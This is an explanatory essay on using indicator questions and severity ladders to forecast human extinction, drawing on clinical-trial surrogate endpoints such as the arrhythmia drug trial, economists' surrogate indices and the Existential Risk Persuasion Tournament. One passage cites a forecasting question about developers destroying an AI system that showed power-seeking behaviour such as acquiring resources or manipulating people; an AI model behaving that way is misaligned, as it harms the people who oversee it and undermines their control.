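# Proxy questions and severity ladders as stand-ins for forecasting human extinction

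## What a stand-in question is and what would make it a good one

In forecasting, a proxy question stands in for a target question that people cannot settle in time to use the answer. People will be able to settle the proxy question, and its answer bears on the target. Proxy questions are common wherever the outcome of interest is slow or rare. Human extinction is the extreme case, because people want to know how likely humanity is to die out by some date, usually 2100, and no forecaster will live to see their forecast scored.

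Forecasting researchers use scores to learn whose forecasts to trust. In a forecasting tournament, participants put probabilities on events of the coming months or years. When a question resolves, meaning that its answer can be declared, the organisers score each forecast, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and lower scores are better. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a tournament that the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that keeping such records can identify people who substantially outperform the baselines. Generalists with records of that kind are called superforecasters.

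Forecasters cannot build a track record on human extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, the question stays open until 2100, and even then the result would only slightly favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10%, since they gave survival probabilities of 99% and 90%. A forecaster who cares only about her score should also answer close to zero whatever she believes, because nobody will award points if extinction happens. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), a study of forecasts on the public platform Metaculus, contains a more general version of this worry, that forecasters are more tempted to misreport their beliefs when the event is further away. The data cannot confirm this because most of the platform's long-range questions have not yet resolved.

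### Sooner or smaller

One way around the difficulty is to ask about something that people will learn sooner. The target question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is whether the world population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The team, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the studies in this field, interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, about earlier events that would change their minds, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. One asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have frozen assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or done one of a few comparable things. A proxy like this, which resolves well before the target date, is called an indicator question. Metaculus'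 *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series that grew out of the study, pairs the extinction question with four nearer-term indicators. The series closes on 1 July 2100.

The other way is to ask about something of the same kind but less severe, such as a global catastrophe, defined here as the loss of at least 10% of the human population within five years. A severity ladder is a series of questions about increasingly large catastrophes, in which each question also covers all the larger ones. Each threshold is a rung. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes a short ladder in which his team asked one set of questions about extinction and a separate set about lesser catastrophes.

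A question about a less severe event does not necessarily resolve sooner. Take the question of whether a catastrophe will kill 10% of humanity by 2100. It could resolve yes in any year, but it can resolve no only when the century ends, on the same day as the extinction question. Unlike extinction, such a catastrophe would leave survivors to count the dead, and the historical record includes disasters that may have come near it. Moving the deadline up to 2030 would bring the answer sooner, but the event would then be so unlikely that we would learn very little from the almost certain no.

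Ladder rungs also differ logically from indicators. Extinction by 2100 includes the lower rungs of the ladder. To get from eight billion people to 5,000 in 75 years, the population would have to shrink by about 60% every five years on average, so it must lose at least 10% in some five-year stretch. An indicator must not overlap with its target in this way, because it would then look very informative without helping anyone. The essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which describes joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, rules out any indicator with the same or overlapping criteria as the target, such as "extinction happens and so does this other thing".

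### The arithmetic of an indicator

Write U for the event in the target question and c for the event in the indicator question, and let P(U|c) be the probability of U given that c happens. Then

P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c).

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, illustrated the identity with a tree of questions and made-up probabilities. The tree gives AI systems a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. If they do, the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45%, and the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% with that growth and 8% without it. The chance of catastrophe in this case is therefore 13.4%. If the AI systems fall short, the corresponding figures are 10%, 5% and 1%, and the chance of catastrophe is 1.4%. Averaging the two cases gives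 an overall forecast of 7.4%.

So a forecaster who holds these views knows that her forecast will rise or fall by six points by 2030, but she cannot know which. If she expected it to rise on average, 7.4% would already be too low and she should raise it now. A coherent forecaster's current probability must therefore equal the expected value of her future probability. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models come up with informative sub-questions, starts from the same identity.

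The two changes in the forecast need not be equally large or equally likely. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%, gives a warning sign a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and would go to 5.5% if it appeared. By the identity, she must go to 0.5% if it doesn't appear. Her forecast then has a 90% chance of falling by half and a 10% chance of rising more than fivefold. Anyone who watches for unlikely warning signs should expect to become slightly less worried most of the time, and this isn't a sign of bias.

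The identity also limits how much an improbable event can contribute, because P(U|c) × P(c) can never exceed P(c). Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo a probability below 0.00001, though it would dramatically raise the risk of nuclear extinction. They put naval skirmishes in the South China Sea at 1% to 10%, but these would hardly change anyone's forecast. A useful indicator has to be more likely than the first event and more informative than the second, and researchers have measures for ranking candidates by how much they would change a forecast.

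Forecasters often violate the identity on their first attempt. McCaslin and colleagues had their survey check that P(U) was larger than P(U|c) × P(c) and ask for a revision if it was not. Someone who gives extinction 1%, the indicator 20%, and extinction given the indicator 10% fails the check, because the last two multiply to 2%. *The promise of conditional forecasting* instead keeps the inconsistency, on the ground that an indicator must be informative if thinking about it changes your mind. In its example, an expert starts at 10% for U, works through a related event, and arrives at 13%. (The 13% could come from giving the event a 20% chance, and U a 45% chance if the event happens and 5% if it does not.) That is a sensible use of an interview, but because the expert's view was changing as the numbers were collected, they cannot also serve as a commitment to update by a stated amount later.

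### The arithmetic of a ladder

On a ladder the second half of the identity disappears. Extinction without a global catastrophe is impossible by definition, so P(U|not c) is zero and only the product remains. With more rungs the product gets longer:

P(extinction) = P(first rung) × P(second rung, given the first) × … × P(extinction, given the last rung).

Each factor after the first is a step probability, the chance that a catastrophe which reaches one rung also reaches the next. The middle rung of the ladder below is near-extinction, which Metaculus defines as a global catastrophe that cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years. The figures are illustrative.

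| | Starting figures | Both steps tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 10% |
| Near-extinction, given a global catastrophe | 5% | 15% |
| Extinction, given near-extinction | 10% | 30% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.45% |

Nobody has observed either of the two steps, so it is hard to rule out probabilities three times as high or as low. Tripling both raises the estimate of extinction ninefold, from one in 2,000 to about one in 220, while dividing both by three lowers it to roughly one in 18,000. History has some bearing only on the first factor. If years of research moved that factor from 10% to 12%, the estimate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.06%.

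### What it means for a proxy to be linked to its target

The claim that a proxy "predicts" extinction risk has three quite different meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The link between a proxy and its target may be a correlation across forecasters, in which people who do well on the proxy tend to give certain answers on the target. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants forecast long-run risks and also predicted what the other participants would say. According to the summary in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper favours the reading that the group with the lower forecasts plausibly had the best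 grasp of its opponents' arguments. Another reading is that people near the middle of a crowd find the crowd easy to predict. Either way, the correlation is a fact about people, and it would exist even if no event before 2100 had any connection with extinction. The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions went with particular forecasts of existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

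A correlation across events means that U happens more often in worlds where c happens, just as rain is more common on days when the barometer falls. This is enough for c to be an indicator of U, and McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees for anything more.

A predictive link between c and U is not enough for choosing a policy, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. A policy needs a causal path from c to U, and a pair of conditional forecasts does not reveal one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still expect more deaths if the government imposes one than if it does not, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Their remedy is to ask what would follow if the policy took effect immediately with all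 else equal. *Forecasting*, an earlier essay by the same writer as *The promise of conditional forecasting*, objects that a world in which only the policy changes can never come about, so nobody can score a forecast about it. I think both points hold, so the remedy addresses the causal question but produces forecasts that cannot be resolved.

The two kinds of link can even have opposite implications for the risk. Another question from *Conditional Trees* is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost above $5 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour such as acquiring significant resources or manipulating people. A yes would be evidence that dangerous systems exist, but it might also frighten governments into action that lowers the risk.

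### Four questions to put to any stand-in

1. When does it resolve?
2. Has anyone ever observed the stand-in and the target together?
3. Who fills the gap between them, and how?
4. What may anyone conclude once it resolves?

Karger and colleagues' 2022 report describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing how far ahead a question should look. Questions about next year get a clear answer soon, but their relevance to extinction is debatable. Questions about 2070 may be closely relevant, but few of the people who answer them will see the result. Forecasts also become less accurate when questions reach several years ahead, according to an article in Lawfare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but acknowledges that extending track records to long-range questions is an open problem.

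In most other fields that use proxies, researchers can observe both the proxy and the outcome it stands for. In medicine, for example, they can measure an early sign and the eventual outcome in the same patients, and some proxies have still failed. No one has observed both a proxy and human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hope that skill at picking indicators one year ahead will carry over to risks in 2030 or 2040, but they concede, "No one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade."

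Forecasters must therefore rely on either a person's judgement or a curve fitted to smaller events and extended. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared methods for quantifying existential risk and found no single best one. They favour wider use of structured expert elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, and they complain that claims from poor applications of the available methods still circulate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose to encourage careful judgement by paying forecasters to predict the median forecast of a separate group, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Their own example shows a weakness in the method. Three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree, but they can agree on zero without doing any work as easily as they can agree on a carefully researched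 figure. Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at least one participant always makes the effort, that the others know it, and that everyone expects careful work to converge on the same number. Even under these assumptions, the forecasters may agree because they share a mistake.

Once an indicator resolves, forecasters can be scored on P(c), the probability they gave the indicator, but not on P(U|c), the probability they gave extinction if the indicator happened. Dai and colleagues add that an indicator either happens or doesn't, so nobody can observe how beliefs would have changed under the other outcome. They get around this by averaging belief changes over 293 prediction-market questions, but human extinction by 2100 is a single question, so it can't be averaged this way. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their forecasters once the indicators begin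 to resolve in 2030, to see whether they update as they said they would. The forecasters could all do so and still be wrong about how the indicators relate to extinction.

The outcome of a lower rung on a severity ladder gives little evidence about the steps above it. If a global catastrophe happened and humanity recovered, that would be a single trial of those steps. On the starting figures in the table, 19 in 20 catastrophes would stop short of near-extinction anyway, so the recovery would hardly change the estimate. If no catastrophe happened by 2100, the steps would be as uncertain as they are now.

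## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour size instead of survival. Surrogates save time and money, because a trial that measures deaths may need thousands of patients and several years, while a laboratory value can change within weeks. But convincing surrogates can fail badly, and the standard example is a heart drug trial that began in 1987.

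### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart before the next normal one is due. In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982) analysed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 survivors and followed them for at least a year. About a quarter had ten or more extra beats an hour, and these patients were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the others. Frequent extra beats tended to occur with other signs of a damaged heart, but they predicted death even after the researchers allowed for those signs. Drugs could control about 90% of such arrhythmias, but Bigger and colleagues pointed out that no definitive trial had tested whether controlling them saved lives.

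Treatment still seemed sensible, because a badly timed extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8% to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year, and usually half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because of arrhythmia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved encainide, flecainide and moricizine, which suppressed extra beats, for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Fleming and DeMets (1996) recount in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although no follow-up trial had tested whether they lowered death rates.

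The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to reveal an effect on deaths, and then planned a trial of 4,400. Patients could enter between six days and two years after a heart attack if they had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. The investigators then took only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed and randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. By the end of March 1989, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed the first stage. The design favored the theory, because everyone who received an active drug had already responded in the desired way.

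The trial's safety board reviewed the interim results on 11 April 1989 and, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they came as a surprise. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months:

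| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The organisers went on comparing moricizine with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped that part early as well. They did so because of excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that chance could easily produce.

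The mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown, according to the 1991 report. Anderson, Platia and colleagues (1994), in *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine*, looked for clues by examining which patients had fared worst. Encainide and flecainide multiplied the death rate by 7.9 among patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave, a particular mark on the electrocardiogram, and by 1.8 among the rest. They also did more harm than expected in patients with fast heart rates or very frequent extra beats. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the drugs were most dangerous in hearts that were short of blood and electrically unstable. Perhaps the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart and had never caused any deaths. Or perhaps they had caused some, and the drugs prevented those deaths but caused more in another way. The trial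 measured only the net effect, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, found that deaths in the trial rose with the frequency of extra beats among patients on the drugs but not among patients on placebo. This does not refute the earlier research by Bigger and colleagues, who had compared patients with many extra beats to patients with few, whereas everyone in the trial had enough to qualify for it. With only 26 deaths in the placebo group, the trial could also easily have missed a real relation.

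The investigators also found about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths among patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress than among those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. The easily suppressed patients were at lower risk to begin with, and encainide and flecainide raised that risk. But a cardiologist who gave the drugs to all her patients, with no placebo group, would probably have seen those who responded outlive those who did not, and could reasonably have credited the drugs.

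The *Preliminary report* left open whether its result applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since extended the result too far, to forms of heart disease the trial did not cover.

### How surrogates go wrong

Fleming and DeMets argue that a measure can correlate with a clinical outcome and still fail as a surrogate for it, and they give four reasons. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease, so that changing it does not change the outcome. The disease may harm the patient by several routes, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may also work by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The most common reason, in their judgement, is that the treatment has other effects on the body that nobody foresaw.

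Lower cholesterol has gone with lower overall mortality in some cases but not in others. A pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs found that they lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%. Someone who knew only that a new treatment lowered cholesterol could not have known whether it would also lower overall mortality.

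Surrogates can also miss a real benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated, dangerous infections because certain immune cells engulf microbes but cannot kill them. Researchers had planned to test interferon-gamma by measuring whether these cells became better at killing microbes, but then extended the trial to count serious infections. The drug reduced infections by 70% with no detectable effect on the laboratory measures. If the researchers had kept to the original plan, they would probably have discarded an effective treatment.

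In HIV trials, the usual surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 major trials, in eight of which treatment delayed AIDS or death. The CD4 count improved significantly in seven of these eight, but it also improved in six of the eight trials in which treatment brought no such benefit. By a rough calculation, a treatment from this set had a 50% chance of working before its effect on the count was known, and a 54% chance (7 in 13) after a favourable count.

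### Three tests and the data they need

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. The idea, as *Informed decision‐making* explains, is that a trial which finds an effect on the surrogate should thereby have validly tested for an effect on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture everything the treatment does to it:

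P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

This condition means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment she received does not improve your prediction of how long she will live. Extra heartbeats do not meet this condition. If fewer extra beats meant a lower risk of death, and the drugs affected survival only by reducing them, patients on the drugs would have died less often, but they did not.

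Prentice's test can use a single randomised trial if researchers record both the surrogate and the true outcome in every patient. Full capture is hard to establish because it requires showing that the treatment has no effect on the outcome beyond what the surrogate accounts for. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, uses the usual practical version of this requirement, which is that the treatment effect must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A trial can meet that version just by being too small to detect a remaining effect. The literal requirement, that no effect remains, is almost impossible to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols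 (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people who plan trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a proportion. Let b be the effect of treatment on the outcome, and let b′ be what remains of it among patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion of the treatment effect explained is

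1 − b′/b.

Suppose a drug saves ten lives per 100 patients (b), and four per 100 when we compare patients with equal surrogate values (b′). Then the surrogate explains 60% of the effect. But the percentage can fall below 0 or above 100 when a treatment also does harm. If a drug saves ten lives per 100 through the surrogate and causes six deaths through a side effect, b is 4 and b′ is −6, so the surrogate "explains" 250% of the effect. If the side effect causes 14 deaths instead, the result is −250%. Like Prentice's test, the calculation can use one trial with both endpoints, but the treatment needs to have a large effect on the outcome, because dividing by a small and uncertain b gives a very unstable result.

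Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs developed a test that compares whole trials. For each trial, researchers estimate the effect of treatment on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the true outcome, b. They then plot one against the other and ask how well a line through the points,

b = c₀ + c₁ × a + error,

predicts the effect on the outcome. The share of the variation in b that the line accounts for is the trial-level R². If it is close to 1, a new trial that measures only the surrogate allows a good prediction of the effect on survival. Researchers report the association among individual patients separately, because it can be strong when the trial-level association is weak. Patients with smaller tumours may live longer than patients with larger ones, for instance, even if drugs that shrink tumours do not lengthen anyone's life.

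Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, in which adding leucovorin to the standard drug, fluorouracil, raised the share of patients whose tumours shrank by at least half from 11% to 23%. Overall survival was almost the same in both groups, with a relative risk of 0.97. Few tumours disappeared completely, many of those that shrank may soon have grown back, and the treatments were toxic enough to shorten some lives.

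Trial-level validation needs far more data than the other tests, since each trial supplies only one point on the plot. Enough patients in these trials must also have suffered the outcome, which can be a problem even when a treatment works well. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts both Prentice's criteria and the trial-level method for highly effective vaccines, where so few vaccinated people fall ill that researchers have little data on how antibody levels relate to illness. A good trial-level correlation also applies only to treatments similar to those on the plot, so one based on the older cholesterol trials would have predicted simvastatin's effects poorly.

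### The surrogate paradox

The worst kind of failure is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines a stricter version, in which improving the surrogate causes a better outcome on average, and explains that the treatment can still do harm even then.

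A side effect is the obvious cause, but the paradox can arise without one. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by one point in seven patients out of ten, and each point shortens their lives by a month. The drug doesn't change the surrogate in the other three, for whom each point would add five months. On average, the drug raises the surrogate by 0.7 points, and an extra point adds 0.8 months of life, since (3 × 5 − 7 × 1)/10 = 0.8. Yet the drug shortens life by an average of 0.7 months, because it raises the surrogate only in the patients harmed by the increase. Multiplying the two averages gives the wrong sign because the first is positive due to the seven patients and the second is positive due to the other three.

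*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of both S and the outcome are taken to be better. Patients with a higher surrogate value must tend to have better outcomes, whichever treatment they receive. Treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least not downwards. At every value of the surrogate, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. This last condition excludes harm that the surrogate does not reflect. It is also the hardest to check, because it requires the outcomes of patients on the new treatment, which researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for.

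According to the short history in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), later researchers found conditions they could test with data, and others worked out bounds on the share of individuals a treatment might harm even when the surrogate result is favourable.

### Approving drugs on an unproven surrogate

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before it has passed these tests. Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then normally run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

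The FDA approved flosequinan, a drug for heart failure, because it helped patients exercise for longer, on condition that the manufacturer completed a trial that counted deaths. In that trial, flosequinan raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Some patients might have chosen the drug anyway, since exercise tolerance matters to them in its own right, but they could not have made an informed choice without knowing about the added risk of death.

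Approval of this kind is a decision to act before the evidence is complete, not a finding that the surrogate is valid. Fleming and DeMets are stricter, and recommend using surrogates to pick promising treatments in early trials. For definitive trials, they recommend using the true outcome unless the surrogate has already been rigorously validated, which they say has rarely happened.

### The economists' surrogate index

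Economists who study education or job training face similar delays, because the effects on adult earnings may take decades to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes combining many early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. A large set of early measures is more likely than any single one to capture everything a programme does.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) explains the method with an imaginary experiment in which randomly chosen parents of eight-year-olds receive cash. The researchers want to know whether the money helps the children finish high school, but so far they only have data on school enrolment, test scores and height up to age ten. They use a separate dataset on children whose later history is known to fit a formula that predicts graduation from the measurements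 at age ten. They then apply the formula to each child in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for families who received cash minus the average for those who did not.

As a made-up example, suppose the formula adds 40 percentage points to a child's chance of graduation if the child is enrolled at age ten, and 10 points for each standard deviation of test scores. If the cash raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and test scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the predicted effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 10 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points.

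*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind such an estimate. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, given what the researchers know about each person. Long-run outcomes must not depend on treatment, given the early outcomes and background characteristics, which is Prentice's idea of full capture applied to a set of measures. And the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment and the separate dataset. Randomisation ensures the first assumption but not the other two. If the cash also improved children's social skills, and these helped them graduate, the formula would miss that part of the effect.

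The method can also fail when early and late outcomes share unmeasured causes. Children with ambitious parents, for example, may be more likely both to be enrolled at ten and to graduate, and the formula then overstates the effect of enrolment. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such confounding invalidates the method even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. In its example of the surrogate paradox, a change to an online service increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention.

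Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training experiment with nine years of follow-up. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, were also 35% smaller than with the full data, because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the early and late outcomes were both employment, measured at different times.

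Bernard and colleagues ran a broader check on nine development experiments with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment, including cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. They hid the long-run outcomes, estimated the effects with surrogate indices, and compared the estimates with the real results. The indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method was used to build them. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating such estimates as a reasonable lower bound. With their preferred method, the standard errors were about half as large as those from the real outcomes, so a researcher who relied on the index would have been more confident in a slightly wrong answer. They also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the formula predicted outcomes better in the separate dataset. This fits the experience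 in medicine, where a measure that predicts outcomes well among untreated people may still fail to predict a treatment's effect.

Researchers knew the direction of the error in the nine experiments only because they had the final results. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) gives a reason to expect the opposite error. In historical data, an early success may attract further investment, and an index built on these data attributes the gains from that investment to the early success. The index will then tend to overestimate the effect of a new treatment.

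Internet companies can repeat the comparison on a larger scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports on Netflix experiments that used a surrogate index based on two weeks of data in place of two-month results. When the index showed a significant improvement, the two-month data also showed one 79% of the time. The index detected 65% of the improvements found in the two-month data. These error rates may be acceptable in exchange for faster results if a company runs hundreds of tests and can reverse a bad decision.

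*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the treatment effect estimated from an index of early figures with the effect on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the two estimates were indistinguishable. But a targeting policy chosen to maximise short-term revenue, over one to six months, did not do detectably better than the status quo. In this case, the early figures were useful for predicting later ones but were a poor goal to optimise for.

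Some firms use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", in which analysts take the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiply it by a conversion factor, and treat the result as the long-run effect on the same metric. The conversion factor is like a step probability on a severity ladder, except that a firm can estimate it from completed experiments.

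### What carries over to extinction

Testing Prentice's criteria requires data on both endpoints from many patients, and estimating the trial-level correlation requires many trials, so neither is possible for extinction. Researchers could instead check whether an indicator predicts smaller disasters and assume that the relation also holds for extinction. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they treat two datasets as comparable, but researchers could never test it for extinction.

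The danger of acting on the proxy itself does carry over. Frequent extra heartbeats may well have been a good way to find heart patients at high risk, but giving those patients drugs to remove the extra beats harmed them. Similarly, the number of false alarms in a nuclear warning system may be quite informative about the risk of accidental war as long as nobody is trying to lower it. If a government orders officials to bring the number down, they can make the sensors less sensitive, which could make the country less safe, or report fewer of the alarms.

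The same can happen with an AI indicator. A forecaster might give extinction a 2% chance if a certain kind of AI accident happens by 2030 and 0.5% if it does not, because its absence would suggest that the systems are less dangerous than she feared. If regulators prevent that kind of accident but change nothing else, she has little reason to lower her forecast to 0.5%. And as with interferon-gamma, a policy could make extinction less likely without changing any indicator she is watching.

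Using several indicators, as the surrogate index does with early outcomes, covers more of the ways a policy might help or harm, but only those that somebody has thought of. Fleming and DeMets blame most failures on effects that nobody anticipated. Doctors can discover such effects by continuing to count deaths. In the arrhythmia trial, investigators learned within two years of the first enrolment that two widely used drugs were killing patients like theirs. No comparable count could show that a policy had made extinction more likely while improving the indicators.

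## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can test people who forecast extinction with questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants answered both short-run and long-run questions between June and October 2022. The tournament also included a short severity ladder.

### How the tournament worked

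The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They faced 59 numbered questions, many with several deadlines, mostly at the end of 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. The institute later gave a total of 172 questions, evidently because it counted each deadline or part separately.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, each participant first forecast alone and then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after a second round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says participants could win prizes for good written arguments. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which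 judged participants on how well they predicted both groups' forecasts.

Few people changed their minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the debate was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he also says he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

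The experts were also an unusual group. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert medians below therefore come from people interested enough in these risks to argue about them for months, whose views may differ from those of their wider professions.

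### Two rungs and the step between them

The lower rung was a global catastrophe, and the upper rung was extinction or a fall in the world population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The "step" columns show the upper rung's median divided by the lower rung's, a rough estimate of the step probability.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Step | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Step |
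|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% | – | – | – |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 11% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, with only about 30 for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers kept the two pathogen questions out of the main tournament because they feared that debating them might produce dangerous ideas. The organisers asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. The table's pathogen figures come from the second survey, which just seven biorisk experts completed.

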